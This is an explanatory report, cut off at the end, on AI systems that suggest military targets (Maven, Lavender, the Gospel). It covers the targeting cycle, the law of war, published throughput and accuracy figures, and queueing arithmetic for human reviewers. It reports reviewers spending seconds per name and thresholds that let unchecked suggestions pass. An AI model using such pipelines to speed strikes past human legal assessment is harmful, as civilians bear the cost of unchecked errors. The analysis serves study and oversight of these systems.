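# AI target suggestions in large numbers and the decisions left to human operators

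## How militaries choose targets and where AI suggestions enter

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, in what order and by what means. Analysts gather intelligence, planners and weapons specialists turn it into proposals, lawyers advise, and a commander decides. In recent years militaries have given part of the analysts' work to artificial intelligence, and some systems now propose targets. A target suggestion is a person, building or object that an AI system puts forward for attack before any human has approved it. People still decide whether to strike, and a reviewer is anyone who checks a suggestion before that decision, whether analyst, lawyer or commander. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed reports of such software from the United States and from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and traced many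 of the difficulties to how people and software work together.

### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, binds everyone who plans or approves an attack. Under the rule of distinction, they may attack only military objectives, which means enemy fighters and objects that contribute to the enemy's military action. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule of precaution, they must do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which leaves room for argument about how much checking is enough.

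An object such as a power plant may serve both soldiers and civilians. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, the alliance's guidance for commanders and their staffs, requires staff to establish that such an object is a military objective in the circumstances of the planned attack before they weigh the civilian harm. NATO also warns staff that putting something on a target list does not make it lawful to attack, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

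*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states that a human being must make that assessment. A commander may take a computer's output into account, but no technical indicator can replace human judgement about whether a person is a lawful target or whether the expected harm is excessive. The people who plan, decide on and carry out the attack remain responsible for it.

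### One target, from first report to assessment

In a hypothetical case, the enemy may be using a warehouse on the edge of a town to store rockets. NATO and US forces would each take the warehouse through a similar six-phase cycle. The cycle starts when the commander sets objectives, before anyone has noticed the building. In NATO operations, the alliance's political council also approves the broad sets of targets, such as rocket supply, from which the staff may choose.

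Intelligence collection managers then direct satellites, drones and listening equipment, informants report, and analysts pick out the warehouse from the buildings around it. The next step is target development, which means gathering and recording the evidence that something is a lawful and useful target. Specialists whom the US military calls targeteers establish what the building is, where it is, what it is used for, why it matters and what it looks like. They keep the answers in an electronic folder, and planning and legal information goes into the same folder in later steps.

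A building's function is usually the hardest of these facts to establish. A satellite picture may show a roof and some trucks, but not what is in the crates. The US Air Force acknowledges in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* that staff usually cannot observe a target's function directly, and that reaching a plausible conclusion can take speculation and a good deal of inference. Any mistake they make here stays in the target's folder when it is passed on.

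Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the evidence before the target goes further. A US commander can also ask the national intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking that the targeteers have understood what it is. Vetting is optional under *JP 3-60* (2018), the US forces' joint targeting manual, and commanders are to reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may also have a civilian use. This is because vetting every target would significantly strain the agencies and take analysts away from the risky cases.

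Validation is the formal check that a proposed target meets legal and military requirements. In NATO, the operations staff lead the process and a board makes the decision. The joint commander or a delegate chairs the board, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. The board considers whether striking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement (the force's orders on when it may use force) allow it, and whether the sources are accurate and credible. If the warehouse passes, it goes on a target list, sometimes with restrictions on how or when to attack it. If it belongs to a hospital, the staff put it on the no-strike list, the register of protected places that the force may not attack. The US Air Force treats validation as continuous until the force has attacked the target or dropped it from consideration.

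Planners choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm together, because the damage depends on the weapon. Weapons specialists pick the points to hit and calculate what kind of munition is needed and how many. For each type of weapon under consideration, trained and certified staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the civilian deaths and damage the strike would cause. Under US Department of Defense rules, whoever authorises the strike may not rely solely on this estimate or any other mechanical or numerical process, and cases above a set level of concern go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

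The commander then receives a draft list of targets in order of priority and approves, rejects or changes it. If the draft holds more targets than the force can attack in the period, the staff draw a line where they expect resources to run out. Authority to approve individual strikes can pass down the chain of command, within limits that depend on the kind of target, the risk and the expected civilian harm.

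Checking continues after a target is approved. In the unit that will fly the mission, planners and intelligence specialists are supposed to confirm that the information from headquarters is valid and accurate, including coordinates and fuse settings. After the strike, analysts assess the physical damage, whether the warehouse can still function, and whether the enemy's overall rocket supply has suffered. This assessment can take days, weeks or months. NATO wants it to include a way of tracking civilian casualties.

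### Planned targets and emerging targets

The warehouse is a planned target, and militaries call the process for handling such targets deliberate targeting. Much of the preparation happens in peacetime. US regional commands keep databases and folders on possible targets for their war plans and update them as intelligence comes in, so a folder can be months or years old when a war begins.

Other targets emerge during operations, too late to be included in the plan, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter and will be gone in an hour. Militaries handle these through dynamic targeting, which usually covers the current 24 hours. Staff in an operations centre follow a shorter sequence: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a response, engage and assess. The US Department of Defense applies the same general standards of intelligence as in deliberate targeting, but accepts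 less detail. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. The two procedures differ in the time available, and the US Air Force calls it a mistake to equate planned targets with fixed ones and emerging targets with mobile ones.

In practice the two mix, and quick final decisions can rest on a lot of earlier work. *JP 3-60* describes a US-led task force in Afghanistan in 2003 that had given one group of fighters priority for a strike. A collection manager assigned intercepts, informants and imagery to them, and analysts worked out a pattern in their movements. Other teams broadcast radio warnings and put up posters telling civilians to keep away. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the group outside a remote village. The task force assessed the likely collateral damage there and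 then, and a gunship identified the group and received clearance to fire.

AI suggestions don't fit neatly into this scheme because a system can produce them in the quantities that peacetime preparation used to yield, but at the pace of an ongoing operation. Quick decisions may then be based on much less human work.

### Where AI contributes

A decision support system is software that gathers data and offers analyses or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) date the first such systems to the 1970s in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Older systems follow rules that people wrote. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and anyone can check the formula. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples. For example, developers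 train a system on many objects labelled as missiles, and it then classifies a new object by how closely it matches them. The result is a probability, and a user may find it hard to tell how the system arrived at it.

Several kinds of model could have worked on the warehouse. Image-recognition models scan satellite pictures for changes and detect vehicles. Language models translate and sort intercepted messages, and other software combines these streams with radar and phone data. Wood and colleagues class all this as intelligence processing, separate from target nomination, in which the software recommends what to attack. The distinction matters for the reviewer. If a system reports more trucks than usual, an analyst still has to work out what the trucks are doing, but a system that lists the building as a rocket store has also supplied the conclusion about its function, which is the part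 of target development most open to error.

The ICRC describes a similar shift from description to recommendation. One output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while another gives 85 percent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends a strike with long-range artillery.

A target suggestion enters the targeting cycle at target development, as a candidate with some of its evidence already attached. Militaries also use software later in the cycle to model the effects of weapons and estimate collateral damage, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think decision support systems could assist at every step. A reviewer may therefore use one program to check the output of another.

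*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike through these stages. In one month, algorithms that scan satellite images flag twelve sites with unusual activity, including a disused community centre. A phone enters the area, and software intercepts and translates a text message from it. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect and cannot reach the translator. A second system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, just enough to class him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the posts, contacts and location data behind the score, skips some of them, and confirms the score. The story shows how many separate machine outputs one human decision can depend on, but it is not evidence of how often analysts skip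 material, because Airwars is a critic of these systems and chose the details.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) sets out the official US definitions, from a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. An autonomous weapon "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The Israeli Harpy drone arguably qualifies, since it has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

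A decision support system does not fire weapons. It may be used days before anyone assigns an aircraft, and the weapon that hits the target may be an ordinary guided bomb. Definitions based on the weapon therefore leave out much of what the software does, and according to Just Security, it is unclear how AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would be classified under them. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

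A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator has selected the target, but the definition does not specify how much thought the selection requires. An operator who accepts a suggestion in seconds has formally selected a target, just like one who studies a folder for a day. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 US diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level depends on the circumstances.

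The legal duties apply in either case, and with a decision support system they fall on reviewers whose working conditions are changing. In a study commissioned by the ICRC, Arthur Holland Michel cites estimates that searching for, recognising and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours, and that shorter tasks could take seconds instead of minutes. Those savings come in the machine's part of the work, and armed forces can buy computing power faster than they can train people to do the rest. A validation board must still meet, a lawyer must read the folder, and a commander must judge whether the expected deaths are excessive.

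In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For example, if the warehouse is one of thousands of suggestions that reach the staff within a few weeks, and the staff has not grown, they may be unable to check it as thoroughly as they once would have.

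## How the systems produce suggestions, and how many

Software can suggest targets by picking out objects in images, scoring people by how closely they resemble known fighters, or combining many kinds of intelligence to propose buildings. The best-documented examples are the US military's Maven programme and two Israeli systems, Lavender and the Gospel. Most public information about the Israeli systems comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the Israeli army disputes parts of their account. US officials have demonstrated Maven publicly but have released little about how often it is right.

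### Finding objects in imagery

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. By 2019 there were more than four million hours of footage from the Middle East, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Bateman and Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, discuss one case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Satellites add to the backlog. In 2022 an executive of the imaging company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

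Maven began with computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises things in images. To train a model, people label each truck, tank or ship in example pictures by hand. One model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. The input is a video frame, satellite picture or radar image, and the output is a labelled box on a screen. On Maven's display, yellow boxes mark possible targets such as ships or bases, and blue boxes mark no-strike zones.

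When software draws a box around a truck in an image, a reviewer can look at the same image and check whether the object is a truck. The box is not yet a proposal to attack, because someone still has to establish whose truck it is and what it carries.

### Scoring people

Israeli intelligence officers described the Lavender system to journalists in April 2024, and Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise their account. Developers trained a model on data about people the army already knew to be members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two armed groups in Gaza. The model then searched surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants for people with similar characteristics, and gave each a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that the person was active in one of the groups' military wings. To turn the scores into a list, somebody has to choose the score above which a name is included,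 so the length of the list is partly a human decision.

The US National Security Agency had tried something similar in Pakistan with its Skynet programme, which used machine learning on phone records to score people by how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. The scores were probably one of several sources of information used for drone strikes.

A person's resemblance to a known fighter in the data is weaker evidence than a picture of a tank, because the fighter's brother, or a shopkeeper who phones him often, may look much like him. A reviewer cannot spot this mistake at a glance, because there is no single image to look at. To check the score properly, the reviewer has to go back to the messages, contacts and movements behind it.

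An air force also needs to know where the person is. The Israeli tracking program Where's Daddy reportedly used phone locations to detect when someone on a target list had entered his home. In February 2023 an Israeli colonel said that an unnamed system with this function did in seconds what used to take hundreds of hours.

The army rejects much of this account. In June 2024 it described Lavender and the Gospel as "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and said human analysts always identify the targets. The officers said intelligence staff checked samples of Lavender's list for the first two weeks of the war that began in October 2023, then treated the list as an order and spent about 20 seconds on each name. Some outside analysts think both accounts may be partly right. They think the army designed Lavender to store intelligence on persons of interest,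 but some officers may have used it to validate targets.

### Proposing buildings

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures. Its exact data sources are not known. WYSU (2023) reported that Blaise Misztal, who works at a US institute that promotes military cooperation with Israel, thinks they probably include phone messages, satellite pictures, drone footage and seismic sensors.

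The outputs include recommendations to attack private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live, according to intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*. The target file also gives the number of civilians an attack on the home is likely to kill. The army says that the software extracts intelligence and passes a recommendation to an intelligence researcher, and that operational and legal staff then examine it further. But a source who had worked in the army's target division said that staff prepared targets "automatically" from a checklist, had no time to examine any of them in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

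The number of buildings the software can propose depends on what the army counts as a target. +972 Magazine's sources divided the targets in Gaza into four groups: ordinary military objects such as rocket launchers and weapons stores; tunnels; high-rises and public buildings, which the army calls "power targets"; and the homes of individual operatives. One security official said that in earlier operations the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members. Once a policy permits such homes, the same software will propose far more targets from the same data.

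Early in the 2023 war, technologists working with Israel's target producers built an app that assigns a bomb, missile or shell to each target as soon as it is ready, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*.

### From a detection to an assigned weapon

US staff now use Maven's detections, along with much else, through the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built around a digital map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected the system to 179 data sources.

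CSIS and Probasco (2024) describe the steps in *Building the Tech Coalition*. If a drone films a mobile missile launcher, for example, a computer-vision model puts a box around it in the video feed. An analyst selects the box and can see data for that spot from radar, intercepted signals and other sources on the same map. If the analyst confirms the label, the launcher becomes a candidate target. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or artillery that could strike it, and the user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike request goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and store the result in the same system.

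Much of the time saved comes from clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that people had used eight or nine separate systems for the work and moved detections between them by hand. If these tasks took up most of the time, a force could work much faster without giving less thought to each target. CSIS concludes that the Maven Smart System allows this "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but provides no measurement of decision quality.

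Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Users can now question the system in ordinary language and have it search documents. The models can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for a list of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude and began to replace it with other companies' models.

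Reports differ on whether these systems find targets. Manson reports that language models do not find targets themselves but speed up the steps towards a quick decision. Sources in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* said that during planning for the 2026 war on Iran, Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Both accounts can be true if vision models and older databases supply the candidates and the language model sorts them. Even then, the ranking matters because a reviewer with limited time is likely to start at the top. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that no algorithm turns raw data into a finished, approved target.

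### Suggestions, approved targets and strikes

Published figures on these systems mix up suggestions, approved targets and strikes. Reviewers approve only some suggestions, and people also add targets that no AI system proposed. Aircraft then attack only some of the approved targets, and one target may need several bombs. In the opening phase of the Iran war, an Israeli official told The Washington Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, an average of nearly two per target.

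News reports often confuse different quantities, such as targets identified and targets struck. The headline of the Ynetnews article is about 12,000 targets that Israeli intelligence had "identified" in Gaza, but the text describes the target directorate "striking" the same number. Most of the large numbers are for targets struck, because governments prefer to announce those. Governments don't reveal how many suggestions reviewers rejected, although the rejection rate would be some of the best evidence of whether anyone was checking. A rate near zero would mean either that the software was almost always right or that reviewers had stopped checking.

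### Israel's before-and-after rates

Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until early 2023, gave the best-known figures. He said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 operation there. The Jewish Press (2024) printed a fuller version of the quotation, in which he added that the military attacked half of them.

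Taken at face value, this is an increase of about 730 times. According to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, Kochavi himself said in December 2022 that the army now needed a month or two, depending on the area, to produce as many targets as it once had in a year, which is only 6 to 12 times faster. The Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran told US public radio that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, whereas the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days, at least 50 times the rate.

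The lowest of the three figures is probably the best measure of the software's own effect. Kochavi's larger figure compares a slow peacetime year with 11 days of war, when every sensor was pointed at Gaza and the enemy was moving and firing. Fifty a year also can't have been the army's usual output, since the army attacked more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014. Mimran's estimate compares officers' finished targets with suggestions that nobody had yet checked.

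+972 Magazine collected the number of targets attacked in each major campaign in Gaza, mostly from official sources. The last column shows daily averages calculated from those figures.

| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023 (first 35 days) | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

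Israeli officers called the 2021 operation the first AI war, yet the army attacked fewer targets a day than it had in 2012. If the new system produced 100 targets on each of the 11 days and the air force attacked half of them, the system supplied about 550 of the 1,500 targets attacked. The rest presumably came largely from lists that analysts had compiled beforehand.

The older campaigns had no way to refill the target list. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets after about ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. In 2023 it still had targets after nearly two months, and *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that it had struck more than 22,000 by mid-December. The Gospel probably helped, but so did a wider idea of what to attack. By the army's own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed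 in the first five days were power targets, compared with nine in the whole 2021 operation. Power targets include high-rises in Gaza City, which the army could find without software.

The target directorate's own numbers are hard to reconcile. According to Ynetnews, it entered the war with several thousand targets, produced about 150 new ones a day, and had tripled its list to over 12,000 about a week into the ground offensive. But tripling a list of 4,000 in under four weeks would take about 300 new targets a day. An Israeli colonel said in October 2023 that the army could now assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. The army attacked 429 targets a day, far more than the directorate's 150, so he may have been counting suggestions that nobody had yet developed into targets.

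The clearest public count of suggestions comes from Lavender, which listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, along with their homes, according to +972's sources as relayed by IMEMC, a Palestinian news site. The Israeli military estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, which may explain part of the difference, but the list should still have prompted questions because it was longer than the estimated membership of the main group it was meant to identify. Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI* reports that officers used the tool to order strikes on "thousands" of people but gives no more exact number, so these reports are not enough to work out what share of the 37,000 the army approved or attacked.

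### Exercises and operations before 2026

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Units practised every step from finding a target to firing on it, first in simulations and then with live rounds at practice targets. Probasco, who interviewed participants and watched one session in June 2023, reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

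This is the strongest public evidence of what Maven does, though it concerns staffing. The military reached the same level of performance in 2003 without modern AI, by using a hundred times as many people. The comparison is also between an exercise and a real war, in which informants lie, civilians move around and the enemy hides. Probasco left out operational details because the system was in use, so readers can't tell how performance was measured.

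Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that a targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The Army hopes to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. Those decisions can include dismissing a target, so the goal does not imply 1,000 strikes an hour.

US forces were using the system in combat by then. In February 2024 they used it to help carry out more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg. She said Maven had helped find possible targets and people had double-checked its recommendations. With that number of strikes, staff could have spent hours on each target.

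Maven's first big operational test was in Ukraine in 2022. American staff passed its detections to Ukrainian forces as "points of information", a phrase they chose to stay short of the legal definition of a target. According to Manson, Ukrainian forces sometimes responded within seconds of an American detection. Ukraine also has its own software, including Griselda, which gathers intelligence from satellites, drones, social media and hacked databases. A government minister has said that its information reaches users in 28 seconds. Between 90 and 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use Kropyva, an app that sends target coordinates to the nearest artillery battery, but it may not use AI. None of these figures shows how many targets AI has suggested in the war.

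### How much of the Iran tempo was due to AI

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March. On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. The total averages about 340 a day. These figures count targets struck and don't show how many Maven suggested.

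Many commentators have credited AI with this tempo, the number of targets a force decides on and attacks in a given time. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what had been possible before the Maven Smart System, but doesn't give the earlier figure. RUSI notes that the US had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and calls the feat "seemingly enabled" by AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could reduce processes that take hours or even days to seconds. Two people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that it had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

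Much of the work was far older, though. A former senior defence official told the Post that the US had been drawing up plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. The Israeli military said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, and another source said planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. Factories and headquarters do not move, so analysts could have listed most of them long before Maven existed.

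Striking 1,000 targets in a day also takes at least that many munitions, as well as the ships and aircraft to launch them. The US had time to move these into position because it chose when to begin. Manson's figures for Maven suggest that the number of targets the system could process did not limit the campaign. She told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. This matches an unnamed official's claim in her book that language models made the system five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither claim comes with a published test. *AI at war* (Pigman, AFP, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the US was striking 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. If Maven really could process 5,000, the campaign was using a tenth of its capacity or less, and something else must have limited the pace,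 whether aircraft, munitions, the time people needed for approval, or a shortage of targets worth a missile.

The first day gets the most attention, but it is poor evidence that AI finds targets faster, because most of that day's list was probably ready before the first missile flew. AI may have helped more with matching over 1,000 targets to weapons and putting the launches in a workable order, which used to take large planning staffs. It probably did more to find targets in the following weeks, when the fixed sites had been hit and the US was looking for launchers and other mobile targets. Manson has reported that Maven contributed to this kind of targeting in Iran.

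Nobody outside the military can put a percentage on Maven's contribution to the 13,000 targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to AFP on how Maven had performed. To settle the question, the military would have to release how many of the targets were on its lists before Maven suggested them, and how long each of the others took to get from detection to approval.

### Published accuracy figures

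Accuracy figures are scarcer than throughput figures, and most are old. In tests reported in 2024, Maven got about 60 percent of its identifications right, compared with 84 percent for analysts at the 18th Airborne Corps. In May 2024, Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the models his agency used met or exceeded human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Only the first claim is backed by test results. The two may refer to different models or tasks, although Whitworth's agency was responsible for producing Maven's vision models.

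Performance also depends heavily on where a model is used. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. American staff had engineers retrain models overnight, and they kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use there. Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed a drop in performance when the weather changed, and the developers corrected it. Retraining can evidently fix such problems, but someone has to notice them first, and there may be little time for that in the opening days of a war in a new country. Figures from Afghanistan or from an exercise are therefore a poor guide to how well Maven worked over Iran.

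A "success rate" can also mean either the share of real tanks that the model found or the share of its boxes that contained tanks. The second is called precision, and for a target list it is the share of suggestions that are correct. Precision matters more to a reviewer because it determines how many suggestions should be rejected, whereas a tank the model misses never reaches the reviewer. Reports on Maven seldom specify which measure they use.

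Officers who spoke to journalists said that intelligence staff checked a sample of Lavender's names early in the 2023 war and judged about 90 percent to be correct. The army was assessing its own system, and the result depended on whom it counted as a member of Hamas. The officers also said that the sample checks stopped after this result. If the army later lowered the cutoff score, or if people changed their phones and fled their homes, the 90 percent figure would no longer have applied to the names that reviewers were approving.

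## The arithmetic of checking a long list

Armed forces don't publish how many people check AI target suggestions or how long each check takes, but arithmetic can still show which combinations of list length, staff and review time are possible. For example, a hypothetical headquarters might use software that produces 1,000 target suggestions in 24 hours. All figures for this headquarters are illustrative.

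One suggestion arrives every 86 seconds, but a reviewer can take longer than that because several people work side by side. The interval between suggestions is easy to confuse with the time a reviewer has for each one. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, converts the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour into one decision every 3.6 seconds. This is correct as an interval, but if 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

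If a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 suggestions takes 500 reviewer-hours. To finish within 24 hours, a headquarters needs 21 people reviewing at all times. With 12-hour shifts that means 42 reviewers, and more once it allows for meals, handovers and days off. If it has only 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours, they have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per suggestion.

The general rule is:

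minimum reviewers at work = suggestions per hour × hours per review

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same limit to institutions such as patent offices, where the number of items multiplied by the time per item must not exceed the reviewers' available time.

The thirty-minute review time is a guess, and the number of reviewers needed rises or falls in proportion to it. An Army colonel reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* that AI had shortened decisions in a simulated fight from as long as five hours to one hour. If one person worked for that whole time, 1,000 suggestions a day would occupy about 208 reviewers at once without the software and 42 with it. Some of those hours were probably spent waiting for data or permission, so the software could save much less human attention than these figures suggest.

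### How the queue grows

With fewer than 21 reviewers, the headquarters falls further behind every hour. Fifteen reviewers finish 30 checks an hour while 41.7 suggestions arrive, so the queue grows by 11.7 an hour. After a day, they have checked 720 suggestions and 280 are waiting, the newest of which will wait more than nine hours. After a week, the backlog is 1,960 and the wait is nearly three days. The backlog keeps growing unless the headquarters slows the suggestions, adds reviewers or changes how they check.

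Just above the minimum, the queue stops growing without limit, but delays can still be long. Suggestions come in bursts, some checks take longer than others, and a team with almost no slack can't quickly clear the backlog from a busy hour. The table shows the average wait in a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times.

| Reviewers at work | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before a check starts |
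|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | grows without limit |
| 21 | 99% | 172 minutes |
| 22 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 23 | 91% | 8 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 2 minutes |

These are long-run averages. A queue that starts empty would take weeks to reach the 172-minute average, so 21 reviewers might cope with an operation lasting a few days. But they would have no spare capacity if one of them fell ill or several difficult cases arrived in a row.

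*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a related model for teams that check AI output. It shows that the average wait is the product of three factors: how busy the team is, how much the cases vary, and how long an average case takes. The first factor is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. It equals 4 at 80 percent, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent, so waits rise steeply near full capacity.

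Variation in checking time matters for targets too. A tank in open desert may take two minutes to check, while a block of flats with an office in the basement may take three hours. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average time per case from 60 minutes to 51, but a few cases now take far longer than the rest. As a result, cases wait longer than before unless the team was already busy more than about 76 percent of the time.

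In their model, the long cases are mistakes that slipped past review and came back to the same team for repair. A wrongly attacked building doesn't come back to the reviewers in this way, so the headquarters' queue could move quickly even if its staff were missing many errors.

### Four ways to clear the backlog

The headquarters with 15 reviewers can add six more, slow down to 720 suggestions a day, cut each check to 21.6 minutes, or let 280 suggestions a day through unchecked. It can also combine these.

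Adding reviewers helps less if the software's output keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. His argument covers institutions that must accept whatever the public sends them and excludes those that control their own volume. An armed force does control its volume, since the commander can tell the staff to generate or show fewer suggestions, so an overloaded target queue is partly a choice.

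Taking longer to review each target may also slow strikes less than it seems, because other things limit how fast a force can strike. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes the later US pace in Iran, 300 to 500 targets a day, to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and probably the time it takes to identify and validate new targets. Reviewing 500 suggestions a day for 30 minutes each would require only 10 or 11 reviewers working at any one time.

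Shortening each check is the easiest way to avoid a backlog, since nobody has to order it. If 15 reviewers each work a little faster as the queue grows, the backlog never appears in any record, and from outside the staff seems to be coping. At the 20 seconds per name that one Israeli officer described, one person could check all 1,000 suggestions in under six hours. The Conversation quotes the Israeli military's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets. Such examinations would need many more people, so figures for the number of analysts and targets would help to test the officer's account against the military's.

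*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system designed to settle clear cases automatically and send only the uncertain ones to human experts. When the experts can't keep up, the system allows a higher error rate so that fewer cases count as uncertain, so the size of the staff determines how doubtful a case must be before a person looks at it. If our headquarters sent 400 of its 1,000 suggestions to people, nine reviewers would be enough. But no person would assess the other 600 suggested targets, and the ICRC holds that the law requires human assessment.

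Reviewers may start sorting suggestions this way without being told to. Bartolucci and Vivo work out which outputs a reviewer should check in order to keep total costs down, including the cost of making other cases wait. It pays to check an output only if its chance of being wrong is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

When the queue is long, each extra minute of review delays more outputs. In one simulated example, as risky outputs became more common and the team became busier, the chance of error below which the rule lets an output pass rose from about 11 percent to 33 percent. A reviewer who follows the rule then passes outputs with nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong, even without laziness or automation bias.

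The loss from a missed error in a strike should be so large that the threshold stays close to zero. In practice, though, the threshold depends on how heavily reviewers weigh that loss. They see a growing queue immediately, but may never learn that a strike killed the wrong people. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona research institute, lists a lack of assessments after strikes among the concerns about Israel's systems.

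### Counting the wrong targets

The number of wrong targets that get through is:

wrong targets approved = list length × share wrong × share of errors missed

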